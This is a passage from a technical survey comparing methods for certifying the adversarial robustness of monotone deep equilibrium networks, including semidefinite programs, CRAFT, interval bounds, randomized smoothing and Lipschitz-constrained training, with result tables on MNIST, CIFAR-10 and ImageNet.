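| L-infinity, 0.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 15% |

The network misclassifies one of the 100 images, so no method can exceed 99% certified accuracy. The Robustness Model reaches this limit at the L2 radius of 0.1 and the L-infinity radius of 0.01, where it certifies every correctly classified image. The Ellipsoid Model fails to certify seven of these images at the L-infinity radius of 0.01. At 0.05 it certifies none, while the Robustness Model still certifies 24.

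Chen and colleagues report that PGD finds adversarial examples for 85 of the 100 inputs at an L-infinity radius of 0.1. That count includes the one image that the network already misclassifies, so the attack changed a correct prediction on 84 of the other 99.

### The margins behind the Lipschitz results

A prediction is certified when its margin τ exceeds 2εL, where L is the Lipschitz constant and ε is the perturbation radius in the network's own units. An L-infinity radius of 0.01 corresponds to ε ≈ 0.0325. At that radius, the margin must exceed 2 · 0.0325 · 824.14 ≈ 53.5 with the closed-form Lipschitz constant as Chen and colleagues apply it, compared with 7.07 for the Lipschitz Model.

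| Norm and radius | Margin needed, Lipschitz Model | Margin needed, closed form |
|---|---|---|
| L2, 0.1 | 3.03 | 3.12 |
| L-infinity, 0.01 | 7.07 | 53.5 |
| L-infinity, 0.05 | 35.3 | 267 |
| L-infinity, 0.1 | 70.7 | 535 |

Each entry counts the images whose margins exceed a threshold, so the certified counts show roughly how the margins are distributed. Both methods certify 91 images for the L2 ball, so 91 correctly classified images have margins above 3.12 and none has a margin between 3.03 and 3.12. At an L-infinity radius of 0.01, the certified accuracy of 24% means that 24 of those margins exceed 7.07. No margin exceeds 35.3, because the Lipschitz Model certifies no images at a radius of 0.05. Of the 99 correctly classified images, 8 have margins of at most 3.03, 67 have margins between 3.12 and 7.07, and 24 have margins between 7.07 and 35.3.

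The closed form gives zero certified accuracy at an L-infinity radius of 0.01 because it requires a margin larger than any in the sample.

With the factor √2 instead of 2, the L2 ball of radius 0.1 needs a margin of only 2.14 with the Lipschitz Model's constant, or 2.20 with the closed form. Some of the eight remaining images might pass, but the published counts aren't enough to tell how many. The same criterion also certifies larger L2 balls than the experiment used. A margin above 7.07 is enough for a raw L2 radius of 0.32, so at least 24 images are robust at that radius.

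At an L-infinity radius of 0.01, the Robustness Model certifies even the eight images with the smallest margins. It bounds the rise in any score gap within that radius of these images by 3.03, while the global Lipschitz constant gives a bound of 7.07.

### Reading the undecided share

At an L-infinity radius of 0.05, the network misclassifies one image, PGD succeeds on 17, the Robustness Model certifies 24, and the remaining 58 are undecided. At 0.1, the Robustness Model certifies nothing and only 15 images are undecided. No sound verifier could therefore certify more than 15% at this radius, so the main obstacle is the network's own lack of robustness.

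All 58 undecided images have certificates at 0.01. Only 15 images survive the attack at 0.1, so at least 43 of the 58 have an adversarial example within that distance. For those 43, the largest radius at which the network is robust lies between 0.01 and 0.1, but we don't know whether it is above or below 0.05. Bisection on each image would locate this radius more precisely than three fixed radii, but it would require solving many more semidefinite programs.

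Part of the undecided share may come from a weak attack. PGD needs the gradient of the scores with respect to the input, and for an equilibrium network, computing it requires solving a second equation, the one for r and y in the Lipschitz Model. If the solver stops too early, the attack moves in the wrong direction, which can make the network look more robust than it is. *How Robust Are Energy-Based Models Trained With Equilibrium Propagation?* (2024) raises this concern about earlier studies that attacked equilibrium networks with approximate gradients. In their main text, Chen and colleagues name the attack library but don't give the number of steps or restarts.

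Because the network has 87 hidden units, a stronger attack takes little extra computation. It can solve the gradient equation directly as an 87 × 87 linear system, restart from many random points in the ball, and start from the candidate input in the first row of the optimal moment matrix. If this attack also fails on the 58 images, a loose relaxation becomes the more likely explanation. The next step would then be to add slope restrictions or products of constraints to the Robustness Model and see how many of the 58 it certifies.

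An undecided share of 58 percentage points is large compared with results for feedforward networks. At an L-infinity radius of 0.1, Raghunathan and colleagues' semidefinite program left 2, 5 and 9 points undecided on three such networks. However, all three were trained for robustness, which can make a network easier to verify as well as harder to attack.

### What 100 images can separate

Chen and colleagues give exact binomial 95% confidence intervals. The lower end is the true rate at which a count at least as high as the observed one would have a probability of 2.5%, and the upper end is the rate at which a count at least as low would have that probability. If none of 100 images are certified, the upper end solves (1 − p)^100 = 0.025, which gives p ≈ 3.6%, so the result is compatible with a certified accuracy of 3% on the full test set.

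| Result on 100 images | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 99 | 94% to 100% |
| 92 | 84% to 97% |
| 82 | 73% to 89% |
| 58 | 47% to 68% |
| 24 | 16% to 34% |
| 15 | 8% to 24% |
| 0 | 0% to 4% |

The drop from 99% to 24% between the L-infinity radii of 0.01 and 0.05 is far too large to be explained by sampling error. The difference between the Robustness Model (99%) and the Ellipsoid Model (92%) at 0.01 is less clear, because their confidence intervals overlap. But both models ran on the same images, and comparing separate intervals ignores which images each model certified. The Robustness Model certifies every image that the Ellipsoid Model does, plus seven more. If each disagreement were equally likely to go either way, the probability of all seven going the same way would be 2 · (1/2)^7 ≈ 1.6%.

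The earlier proof already shows that the Robustness Model is at least as tight, provided both models use the same constraints. The sample adds only a rough estimate of how often the difference matters. Seven disagreements in 100 images are compatible with any true rate from 3% to 14%.

Two verifiers are much harder to tell apart when they are tested on different sets of 100 images than when they are tested on the same set. With different sets and certified accuracy near 24%, their accuracies would have to differ by about 12 points before the difference could be distinguished from sampling error. With shared images, six disagreements are enough if the same verifier certifies the image in all six.

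The intervals assume a random sample, but the experiment used the first 100 images in the file. They also treat the network as fixed, so they don't cover variation between training runs. *Semialgebraic Representation of Monotone Deep Equilibrium Models* bases its conclusions about monDEQs on a single trained network, while *CerDEQ* (2022), which trains equilibrium networks for certification, reports averages over five training runs.

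Raghunathan and colleagues used 1,000 random test images, which narrows an interval around 82% to roughly 79–84%. At the speed reported for the monDEQ, the Robustness Model could take up to 375 hours on 1,000 images.

### Is a monDEQ more robust to L2 perturbations?

Chen and colleagues conclude from the table that monDEQs are much more robust to L2 than to L-infinity perturbations. At equal radii, every classifier is at least as robust to L2 perturbations, because the L2 ball lies inside the L-infinity ball. Only the size of the difference could show something particular to monDEQs, and much of that difference is due to the number of pixels.

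For 784-pixel images, a radius of 0.1 is a very different test in the L2 and L-infinity norms. The L-infinity ball of that radius contains points at an L2 distance of √784 · 0.1 = 2.8 from its centre, and an L2 ball of the same volume would have a radius of about 1.36.

To see how this affects robustness, suppose the score gap is linear with gradient g. Its largest increase is ε times the Euclidean length of g on the L2 ball, and ε times the sum of the absolute values of g's entries on the L-infinity ball. The L-infinity increase equals the L2 increase if the gap depends on a single pixel, and is 28 times as large if it depends equally on all of them. It is about 22 times as large if the entries of g look like independent normal random numbers. A linear classifier of that kind would tolerate L2 radii about 22 times as large as its L-infinity radii, even though it has no equilibrium layer.

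The two bounds from the Lipschitz Model, 108.84 and 4.67, have a ratio of about 23, similar to the ratio for that linear classifier. The similarity is only suggestive, because neither bound is exact and the two measure the change in the scores in different norms.

The experiment also tests only one L2 radius, 0.1, and every correctly classified image passed, so the results do not show the radius at which robustness ends. Every correctly classified image also passed the L-infinity test at radius 0.01, and the L2 test is not necessarily harder than that one. If the gap between class scores is linear in the input, the L-infinity test is harder when the gradient's L1 norm is more than 10 times its L2 norm.

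The L-infinity attacks also give upper bounds on attack accuracy at larger L2 radii. Every adversarial example within an L-infinity distance of 0.1 is also within an L2 distance of 2.8, so attack accuracy at that L2 radius can be at most 15%. By the same argument, it is at most 82% at an L2 radius of 1.4. A better comparison would measure certified and attack accuracy at several L2 radii from 0.1 to 2.8 for both the implicit network and a feedforward network.

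The monotonicity condition is still a reason to expect this monDEQ to do relatively well under L2, since it limits the Euclidean sensitivity of the hidden state and m = 20 is large. Chen and colleagues note in their conclusion that controlling monotonicity in training can keep the L2 Lipschitz constant small but gives no comparable guarantee for L-infinity. They suggest adapting the training to the L-infinity norm.

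### The contrast with feedforward networks

Chen and colleagues also contrast their result with ordinary deep networks, which they describe as robust on MNIST at an L-infinity radius of 0.1. As evidence, they cite the work of Raghunathan and colleagues, whose networks were trained very differently.

| Network | Training | Certified accuracy | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| monDEQ, 87 hidden units | Ordinary | 0% | 15% |
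| Feedforward, layers of 200, 100 and 50 units | Against PGD attacks | 82% | 91% |
| Feedforward, 500 hidden units | To minimise a linear program's bound | 80% | 82% |
| Feedforward, 500 hidden units | With a penalty on a gradient bound | 80% | 85% |

All figures are for an L-infinity radius of 0.1, and the certified accuracies come from the Robustness Model and its feedforward predecessor. The first feedforward network was trained against 40-step attacks with a radius of 0.3, three times the test radius. The other two were trained with methods that produce their own certificates. The method based on a linear program comes from *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* (2017), which reports a guaranteed error of 5.8% for an MNIST network. Training in that paper took 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as usual.

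Unlike the feedforward networks, the monDEQ had no robust training, so the comparison mixes the effects of architecture and training. The monDEQ also has 87 hidden units, compared with 350 or 500 in the feedforward networks. One could isolate the effect of architecture by training a feedforward network of similar size and accuracy without robust training, or by giving the monDEQ the same robust training.

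When later work trained equilibrium networks for L-infinity robustness, their supposed disadvantage largely disappeared. *Certified Robustness for Deep Equilibrium Models via Interval Bound Propagation* (Wei and Kolter, 2022) reports certified robustness comparable to that of feedforward networks of similar size. On CIFAR-10 with a radius of 8/255, *CerDEQ* reports a certified error of 64.98%, compared with 65.58% for a convolutional network. Neither result is for the 87-unit monDEQ, but both make training a more plausible explanation for its 0% certified accuracy than the equilibrium layer.

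The equilibrium layer doesn't provide robustness by itself, either. *How Robust Are Energy-Based Models Trained With Equilibrium Propagation?* recounts that researchers expected equilibrium models to resist small perturbations because a fixed point can attract nearby states, but experiments showed otherwise. The attraction acts on the hidden state while the input is unchanged, whereas an attacker changes the input, which moves the fixed point.

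### Errors that spoil comparisons

Raw and normalised radii are easy to confuse, and doing so can greatly change a result. Entering an L-infinity radius of 0.1 directly into the normalised MNIST network tests a raw radius of only 0.031. Judging by the neighbouring rows of the table, attack accuracy at that radius should be between 82% and 99%, compared with 15% at a raw radius of 0.1.

The treatment of misclassified inputs matters a great deal on CIFAR-10, though it hardly matters for a network that gets 99 of 100 images right. The best network in *CerDEQ* has an ordinary error of 49.97% and a certified error of 64.72%, so its certified accuracy is 35% over all images and 71% over the correctly classified ones. A third convention counts an image as certified whenever the prediction provably stays the same, even if that prediction is wrong. This measures stability, so a network that always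 predicts the same class would score 100%.

Clipping perturbed pixels to the valid range of 0 to 1 is a subtler source of mismatch. The semidefinite programs of Chen and colleagues don't clip, so for a black pixel and an L-infinity radius of 0.1, they allow values from −0.1 to 0.1, although only those from 0 to 0.1 are possible. If a score gap rises when that pixel gets darker, clipping removes the pixel's contribution. Most of an MNIST image is black background, so clipping could raise certified accuracy noticeably.

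Clipping the L-infinity ball does not change the size of the program. It only replaces the constraint on each pixel i with (x_i − l_i)(h_i − x_i) ≥ 0, where l_i and h_i are the lowest and highest permitted values of that pixel. Clipping the L2 ball adds 784 constraints, which rule out the rotation that reduced the matrix from 872 rows to 175.

If only the attack clips images to the valid pixel range, certified accuracy still cannot exceed accuracy under attack, because a certificate for the unclipped ball also covers the clipped one. If only the verifier clips, an attack may succeed on a certified image by setting a pixel to −0.1, even though both programs work correctly.

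## Comparing with verifiers that do not use semidefinite programming

At an L-infinity radius of 0.05, the Robustness Model left 58 of 100 MNIST images undecided. CRAFT, the verifier of Müller and colleagues, certifies more images on the same network and takes about 16 seconds per image, compared with ten minutes for the Robustness Model. It runs the solver's loop on whole sets of hidden states, without the merging step that made Kleene iteration too imprecise.

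### Running the solver on a set of states

CRAFT starts from the equilibrium at x0 and applies one solver step for all inputs in the ball at once, which gives a set containing every state the step could produce. It then applies the next step to this set, and continues until a step produces a set that lies inside the previous one. That set contains the equilibrium of every input in the ball.

This is because, for any fixed input in the ball, the ordinary solver stays in the set at every step if it starts there. The solver converges to the equilibrium, which is also in the set because the set includes its boundary.

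The two-unit network from the first section shows this with simple boxes. For a radius of 0.05 around (0.2, 0.5), suppose the current set is

0.09 ≤ z1 ≤ 0.16, 0.05 ≤ z2 ≤ 0.12

One step gives values of z1 between 0.093 and 0.155 and values of z2 between 0.054 and 0.116. The new box lies inside the old one, so it contains all the equilibria. It is still too large for a certificate, because z1 − z2 could be as low as −0.023.

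CRAFT therefore keeps applying solver steps to tighten the set, without requiring each new set to lie inside the old one. A solver step leaves an equilibrium where it is, so a set that contains all the equilibria still contains them after the step. Müller and colleagues prove this for the damped iteration with any α from 0 to 1, including values for which the solver might not converge, and they search for a good α for each image. This second phase is essential. When they also required the final set to lie inside its predecessor, CRAFT certified none of the 100 images instead of 30.

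The proof for the first phase assumes that the solver converges. For sets one step apart, it would be enough that the equilibrium is unique. The sets are closed, bounded and convex, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem the set contains a state that the step does not move, and this must be the equilibrium. But CRAFT's implementation also compares sets that are several steps apart, and there the proof needs convergence. For example, the undamped solver for the two-unit network alternates between (0, 0) and (0.7, 0.3), so a small set around (0, 0) returns to itself after two steps without containing the equilibrium.

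### The CH-Zonotope and its inclusion check

Boxes lose too much information. In the example, further steps shrink the box only until the lower bound on z1 − z2 reaches −0.0115. Even the smallest box around the true equilibria has a corner where z1 = z2, so no box can certify this input. That corner combines the lowest z1, which requires x2 = 0.45, with the highest z2, which requires x2 = 0.55.

A zonotope can represent such connections. It consists of all points a + Aν, where a is the centre and every entry of ν lies between −1 and 1. The columns of A are directions in which several units can change together. In the example, two columns, one for each pixel, describe the equilibria exactly and give the true lower limit of 0.0154.

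A linear map only multiplies a and A by a matrix, but a ReLU whose input can be negative or positive requires an approximation. CRAFT encloses the ReLU's graph between two parallel lines. If the input ranges from −1 to 3, the lines are 0.75x and 0.75x + 0.75. The upper line is the same as in the triangle relaxation, while the lower one allows negative outputs. Each such ReLU adds an error term to cover the gap between the lines, so the number of columns grows with every step.

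This growth makes it hard to check whether one zonotope lies inside another. The exact problem is co-NP-complete, and an accurate approximation by linear programming takes on the order of p⁶ operations for p hidden units. Müller and colleagues therefore introduce the CH-Zonotope, which adds a box to the zonotope:

a + Aν + diag(b)η

The entries of η also lie between −1 and 1. Before a comparison, CRAFT makes A square and invertible by replacing the columns of the outer set with p new ones that define a set enclosing the old one. It chooses the directions of the new columns by principal component analysis.

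To compare an inner set (a′, A′, b′) with an outer set (a, A, b), first suppose that the centres coincide and there are no boxes. In the coordinates of the outer set, a point A′ν′ of the inner set becomes A⁻¹A′ν′. Its entries cannot exceed the row sums of |A⁻¹A′|, so the inner set lies inside the outer one if every row sum is at most 1. In general, the outer box absorbs what it can of the inner box and the shift between the centres. The remainder, d = max(0, |a′ − a| + b′ − b), counts as additional columns, and the condition becomes

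|A⁻¹A′|1 + |A⁻¹diag(d)|1 ≤ 1

where the 1 after each matrix is a vector of ones and the inequality applies to every entry. Inverting A and multiplying the matrices takes on the order of p³ operations when A′ has a fixed multiple of p columns.

The check can miss an inclusion but never reports a false one. On a network with 40 hidden units, it was on average 1.8% less precise than the linear program and more than 10,000 times faster. A single check with the linear program took over 500 seconds on average, and CRAFT needs hundreds of checks per image.

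Müller and colleagues also enlarge the set slightly each time they replace its columns, because a looser set shrinks more under the next step, which makes inclusion easier to detect. Without the enlargement, CRAFT found an enclosing set for only 50 of 100 images and certified nine. With boxes alone, it found a set for every image in less than half a second but certified none.

### CRAFT against the Robustness Model

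Müller and colleagues ran both verifiers on the first 100 MNIST test images, using the 87-unit network of Chen and colleagues and a 40-unit network of their own. Times are averages over the correctly classified images.

| Hidden units | L-infinity radius | Attack accuracy | Robustness Model | CRAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.01 | 98% | 98%, 402 s | 98%, 1.0 s |
| 40 | 0.02 | 95% | 88%, 358 s | 94%, 8.8 s |
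| 40 | 0.05 | 70% | 18%, 196 s | 36%, 17 s |
| 40 | 0.07 | 29% | 5%, 121 s | 8%, 21 s |
| 40 | 0.1 | 10% | 0%, 63 s | 0%, 13 s |
| 87 | 0.01 | 99% | 98%, 1,388 s | 99%, 1.4 s |
| 87 | 0.02 | 98% | 92%, 1,187 s | 98%, 2.7 s |
| 87 | 0.05 | 75% | 24%, 600 s | 30%, 16 s |
| 87 | 0.07 | 42% | 5%, 388 s | 5%, 15 s |
| 87 | 0.1 | 8% | 0%, 214 s | 0%, 9.8 s |

CRAFT certifies at least as many images in every row. The 25% higher certified accuracy reported in its abstract matches only the row for 87 units and a radius of 0.05. In that row it certifies 30 images instead of 24, a relative gain of 25%, or six percentage points. For 40 units at the same radius, CRAFT certifies twice as many images.

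Those six images depend on an optional refinement, in which CRAFT adjusts the slopes of the parallel lines around each ReLU by gradient descent. CRAFT does this only for images it is already close to certifying. Without the refinement, it certifies 24 images, as many as the Robustness Model.

The claimed speed-up of two orders of magnitude fits some rows but not others. The ratio of the two times ranges from about 5 to 990, with a geometric mean of about 47. It falls as the radius grows, partly because the Robustness Model can stop at the first rival class it fails to exclude. At a radius of 0.1 on the larger network, 214 seconds is enough to solve only about 1.4 of the nine programs. Hardware may also matter, since CRAFT ran on a GPU, while Chen and colleagues reported similar times for their programs on a laptop.

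The experiment also leaves fewer images undecided than in the previous section. Müller and colleagues used a stronger PGD attack, with 20 restarts and 50 steps targeting each incorrect class in turn. On the 87-unit network, this attack lowers accuracy under attack from 82% to 75% at a radius of 0.05 and from 15% to 8% at 0.1. With CRAFT's 30 certificates, the undecided share at 0.05 falls from 58% to 45%. The earlier attack was therefore too weak and the semidefinite bound too loose, but most of the previously undecided images remain undecided.

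CRAFT could also help the Robustness Model, because CRAFT's enclosing set gives a range for every hidden unit within seconds. One could use these ranges to delete inactive units and add triangle cuts.

Semidefinite programming keeps an advantage for L2 balls. The smallest box around an L2 ball of radius 0.1 is the L-infinity ball of the same radius. CRAFT certifies no images on that box, while the Robustness Model certifies every correctly classified image on the L2 ball. Passing the L2 ball through U before enclosing it would give a tighter box, because each entry of Ux then changes by at most ε times the L2 norm of the corresponding row of U. But this box would still include points where all the entries change by a large amount at once, which the L2 ball rules out and the semidefinite program takes into account.

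### Larger networks

CRAFT's largest network has 800 hidden units and the earlier network has 87, so the claimed one order of magnitude in scale is a factor of about nine.

| Dataset | Network | Hidden units | Radius | Accuracy | Attack accuracy | CRAFT | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Fully connected | 100 | 0.05 | 96% | 73% | 24% | 13 s |
| MNIST | Fully connected | 200 | 0.05 | 99% | 80% | 26% | 14 s |
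| MNIST | Convolutional | 648 | 0.05 | 97% | 80% | 68% | 22 s |
| CIFAR-10 | Fully connected | 200 | 2/255 | 63% | 36% | 22% | 17 s |
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional | 800 | 2/255 | 55% | 32% | 29% | 41 s |

Running time is the main obstacle to applying semidefinite programming to the convolutional MNIST network. By the operation counts for interior-point methods, each program would take 12 to 18 times as long as for 87 units, so nine programs would take roughly four to seven hours per image. Müller and colleagues attribute the 87-unit limit to the semidefinite solver, but the matrix for this network would have 1,433 rows, and Mosek can handle 5,000.

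The convolutional networks are easy to verify, even though none of them was trained for robustness. Only 12 of 100 images remain undecided on MNIST and three on CIFAR-10. The poor results on fully connected monDEQs therefore don't hold for monDEQs in general.

CRAFT can also certify decisions over a large part of the input space instead of a small ball around one input. Müller and colleagues trained a 100-unit monDEQ to recommend one of five manoeuvres to an aircraft that meets another. By repeatedly splitting the input space, they certified the recommendation on 82.8% of the relevant region. Most of the remainder should lie near boundaries between recommendations, where no certificate is possible, but they also found a small uncertified pocket surrounded by a region certified for a single recommendation.

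### Interval bounds from a doubled network

Boxes certify little on ordinary monDEQs, but they are easy to compute, and one can train a network to make them tight. Wei and Kolter compute the box as the equilibrium of a network with twice as many hidden units, which avoids a set iteration. *CerDEQ* does the same.

Let W⁺ contain the positive entries of W and W⁻ the negative ones, with zeros elsewhere. Let h_hi and h_lo be the largest and smallest values of each entry of Ux + u on the ball. The upper and lower bounds then solve

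z_hi = ReLU(W⁺z_hi + W⁻z_lo + h_hi)

z_lo = ReLU(W⁺z_lo + W⁻z_hi + h_lo)

Each bound also appears in the equation for the other because a negative weight turns a low input into a high output. If one runs the original network and the doubled one from zero, every state of the original stays between the two bounds. If both converge, the original network's equilibrium also lies between the bounds.

*CerDEQ* guarantees convergence by keeping the norm of the doubled weight matrix below 1. This norm equals that of |W|, the matrix of absolute values, so the condition resembles the conservative test of El Ghaoui and colleagues from the first section. Subtracting the two equations shows that the interval bounds are never wider than the entrywise bound of El Ghaoui and colleagues, and are equally wide if every unit stays active. This explains the box in the two-unit example, where at a radius of 0.05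 the entrywise bound lets the output fall by 0.05, from 0.0385 to −0.0115.

Many monDEQs violate this condition. Monotonicity requires every diagonal entry of W to be at most 1 − m, so for m = 20 these entries are −19 or lower and the norm of |W| is at least 19. Strong negative feedback also makes the bounds needlessly wide. For a single unit z = ReLU(−4z + x) with x between 0 and 1, the true range of z is from 0 to 0.2, but the doubled equations give a range from 0 to 1 because they allow the z on the right side to differ from the z on the left.

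The mixed monotone contractive approach, which comes from control theory, avoids this by treating a unit's feedback to itself separately. For a ReLU network, this amounts to solving for each unit before computing intervals:

z_j = ReLU(Σ_{k≠j} W_jk z_k + (Ux + u)_j)/(1 − W_jj)

The division is safe because monotonicity makes 1 − W_jj at least m. For the single unit, this gives the exact range from 0 to 0.2. The intervals converge if, in every row, the absolute values of the off-diagonal weights sum to less than 1 − W_jj, possibly after rescaling the units. The resulting bounds are at least as tight as plain interval bounds and usually tighter, but they still form a box, so they cannot certify the two-unit example either.

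Certified accuracy therefore depends mostly on training. On CIFAR-10 at an L-infinity radius of 8/255, *CerDEQ* reports an average certified accuracy of 35.0% after 200 epochs, and quotes 33.1% after 280 epochs for Wei and Kolter's IBP-MonDEQ. In its best run, 35.3% of images are certified and 37.9% survive a 20-step PGD attack, which leaves fewer than 3% undecided. One would hope for a gap this small from a network trained to have tight intervals.

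On Tiny ImageNet, a dataset of small photographs, *CerDEQ* certifies 17.8% of images at a radius of 1/255, compared with 17.6% for a seven-layer convolutional network. At 8/255, the figures are 5.55% and 4.56%. The second difference is only about one percentage point, though the paper describes it as an improvement of almost 20%. A network built from a different type of neuron reaches 5.78%.

### Randomized smoothing

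Randomized smoothing certifies a smoothed classifier rather than the original network. The smoothed classifier runs the network on many copies of the image, each with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added to every pixel, and returns the most frequent class. *Certified Robustness for Deep Equilibrium Models via Serialized Random Smoothing* (Gao, Hou and colleagues, 2024) applies this method to equilibrium networks.

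Suppose that the network chooses class A with probability at least p_A under the noise. Moving the input by a distance δ lowers this probability most if the network's decision boundary is a flat plane perpendicular to the move. Even then, the probability stays at or above

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − δ/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This exceeds one half as long as δ is below

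R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A)

so R is a certified L2 radius. If p_A is 0.84, for instance, R is about σ.

The argument uses only the network's predictions, so it needs neither monotonicity nor an exact equilibrium, and the size of the network affects only the running time. But the certificate is probabilistic, because the true p_A is unknown and Gao and colleagues estimate a lower bound on it from 10,000 noisy copies of the input. Each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong. The deployed classifier also has to average over noise for every prediction.

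Solving 10,000 equilibrium problems for each image takes a long time. Gao and colleagues speed this up by starting the solver for each batch of noisy copies from the solutions for the previous batch, which are usually close. The solver then often needs only one or three steps instead of 30. But the predictions are no longer independent, and a solver stopped early may repeat an earlier answer. Gao and colleagues therefore rerun a random subset of the copies with the full solver and estimate an upper limit on the share of the fast solver's class A predictions that are wrong. If 9,000 copies chose A and the limit is 2%, they count only 8,820. For σ = 0.5, this lowers the certified radius from about 0.61 to 0.57.

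Their base network is a multiscale deep equilibrium model (MDEQ), which processes an image at several resolutions at once. It is trained on images with the same kind of noise. The table shows the larger CIFAR-10 network with σ = 0.5 and the ImageNet network with σ = 1.

| Dataset and solver | Certified accuracy at L2 radius 0.5 | At radius 1 | At radius 1.5 | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
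| CIFAR-10, 30 steps | 45% | 23% | 12% | 12.9 s |
| CIFAR-10, 3 serialized steps | 45% | 23% | 11% | 2.6 s |
| CIFAR-10, 1 serialized step | 45% | 22% | 12% | 1.8 s |
| ImageNet, 14 steps | 39% | 33% | 28% | 88.3 s |
| ImageNet, 3 serialized steps | 39% | 33% | 28% | 27.5 s |
| ImageNet, 1 serialized step | 34% | 32% | 27% | 15.2 s |

The serialized method is three to seven times as fast and loses little certified accuracy, except when it takes a single step on ImageNet at small radii. A smoothed feedforward network, ResNet-110, certifies 41%, 23% and 9% of CIFAR-10 images at the same three radii, so the equilibrium layer is at no disadvantage here.

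With less noise, certified accuracy drops abruptly to zero. For σ = 0.25, the larger CIFAR-10 network has a certified accuracy of 32% at a radius of 0.75 and zero at 1. The number of samples is enough to rule out a radius of 1. Even if all 10,000 copies agree, the lower bound on p_A is only about 0.9993, which limits the radius to 3.2σ, or 0.8 for σ = 0.25. More samples would raise this limit, but only slowly. Gao and colleagues attribute the drop to the network's weakness under stronger noise.

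Gao and colleagues also compare smoothing with networks whose training limits their Lipschitz constant, using figures from *Exploiting Connections between Lipschitz Structures for Certifiably Robust Deep Equilibrium Models* by Havens, Araujo and colleagues. At an L2 radius of 72/255, about 0.28, the better of those networks certifies 46% of CIFAR-10 images, while smoothing certifies 53% with one serialized step and 56% with three. The 56% is hard to reconcile with the 54% that Gao and colleagues report elsewhere for three steps at the smaller radius of 0.25.

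### What can be compared

Most of these results come from different networks. Rows in the table with the same letter use the same network or, for smoothing, the same base network, so their differences reflect the verifier. The exception is the two rows marked C, which share a dataset and radius but differ in network and training.

| Verifier | Norm and radius | Dataset | Network | Training | Guarantee | Certified accuracy | Time per image | Group |
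|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness Model | L2, 0.1 | MNIST | monDEQ, 87 units | Ordinary | Deterministic | 99% | 1,350 s | – |
| Robustness Model | L-infinity, 0.05 | MNIST | monDEQ, 87 units | Ordinary | Deterministic | 24% | 600 s | A |
| CRAFT | L-infinity, 0.05 | MNIST | monDEQ, 87 units | Ordinary | Deterministic | 30% | 16 s | A |
| CRAFT | L-infinity, 2/255 | CIFAR-10 | Convolutional monDEQ | Ordinary | Deterministic | 29% | 41 s | – |
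| Intervals, IBP-MonDEQ | L-infinity, 8/255 | CIFAR-10 | IBP-MonDEQ | For tight intervals | Deterministic | 33.1% | One doubled solve | C |
| Intervals, CerDEQ | L-infinity, 8/255 | CIFAR-10 | Three DEQ layers | For tight intervals | Deterministic | 35.0% | One doubled solve | C |
| Smoothing, 30 steps | L2, 0.5 | CIFAR-10 | Large MDEQ | With noise | Probabilistic | 45% | 12.9 s | D |
| Smoothing, 3 serialized steps | L2, 0.5 | CIFAR-10 | Large MDEQ | With noise | Probabilistic | 45% | 2.6 s | D |
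| Smoothing, 14 steps | L2, 1 | ImageNet | Small MDEQ | With noise | Probabilistic | 33% | 88.3 s | E |
| Smoothing, 3 serialized steps | L2, 1 | ImageNet | Small MDEQ | With noise | Probabilistic | 33% | 27.5 s | E |

Converting the radii makes the CIFAR-10 rows comparable across norms. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so an L2 ball of radius 0.5 contains the L-infinity ball of radius 0.5/√3,072 ≈ 0.009, or 2.3/255. The smoothed MDEQ is therefore certified on at least 45% of images at an L-infinity radius of 2/255, compared with the 29% that CRAFT certifies on its convolutional monDEQ. But only 32% of images survive the attack on that monDEQ, so the difference comes from the network and its training, not from a weakness of CRAFT.

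At 8/255, the same conversion requires an L2 radius of 1.74. None of the smoothed CIFAR-10 networks certifies more than 15% of images even at 1.5, so interval training certifies far more images at 8/255.

Among these methods, CRAFT gives the best L-infinity results for ordinary monDEQs on MNIST, and the Robustness Model is still the best choice for L2 balls when the network itself needs a deterministic certificate. *CerDEQ* has the highest certified accuracy of the equilibrium networks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and on Tiny ImageNet. For L2 perturbations on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, smoothing performs best if a probabilistic guarantee is acceptable.

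A brief search for preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no newer verifier with results on these benchmarks, although it may have missed some. It did find two related works from 2026, one by Borisevich and the other titled *Lipschitz Multiscale Deep Equilibrium Models*, but both are mainly about computing equilibria reliably.

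## Training networks that carry their own certificate

One can restrict a network's weights so that a chosen Lipschitz bound γ holds for all inputs throughout training, which removes the need to solve a semidefinite program afterwards. A prediction with margin τ then has a certified L2 radius of τ/(√2γ). In *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on such networks, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) say that a certificate takes a single forward pass to compute. For an implicit network, that pass requires solving for one equilibrium.

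### Building W from free matrices

The Λ-LMI guarantees the bound γ if some positive diagonal matrix Λ satisfies

2Λ − ΛW − WᵀΛ − (1/γ)CᵀC − (1/γ)ΛUUᵀΛ ⪰ 0

The weights are fixed after training, so only Λ is unknown, but during training the weights also vary and their products with Λ make the condition nonconvex. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) cites this nonconvexity to explain why LipSDP, the feedforward version, does not fit standard gradient training. Treating ΛW and ΛU as the unknowns restores a linear matrix inequality, but training then needs projections or barrier terms to keep the matrix positive semidefinite. Revay and colleagues consider these additions a major bottleneck even for networks with 100 units or fewer. They cite an earlier method that took almost 50 times as long to train with the semidefinite program as without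 it.

Their Lipschitz-bounded equilibrium network (LBEN) needs neither. Training adjusts U, C, a p × p matrix V, an antisymmetric matrix S and a vector d, all without constraints. The network then uses Ψ = diag(e^d), which is always positive, and a small constant ν > 0 to compute

W = I − Ψ(CᵀC/(2γ) + Ψ⁻¹UUᵀΨ⁻¹/(2γ) + VᵀV + νI + S)

Setting Λ = Ψ⁻¹ verifies the bound. The antisymmetric part S cancels, and the terms with C and U cancel those in the inequality, leaving 2VᵀV + 2νI, which is positive definite. Conversely, any W that satisfies the strict inequality has this form for a small enough ν, so the construction includes every W that the Λ-LMI could certify. Without the terms in C and U, and with d = 0, the construction reduces to the monDEQ parametrisation.

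A single hidden unit shows what the formula does. Let z = ReLU(wz + gx), with the score cz. Where the unit is active, the score has slope cg/(1 − w), and the formula sets

1 − w = ψc²/(2γ) + g²/(2γψ) + ψ(v² + ν)

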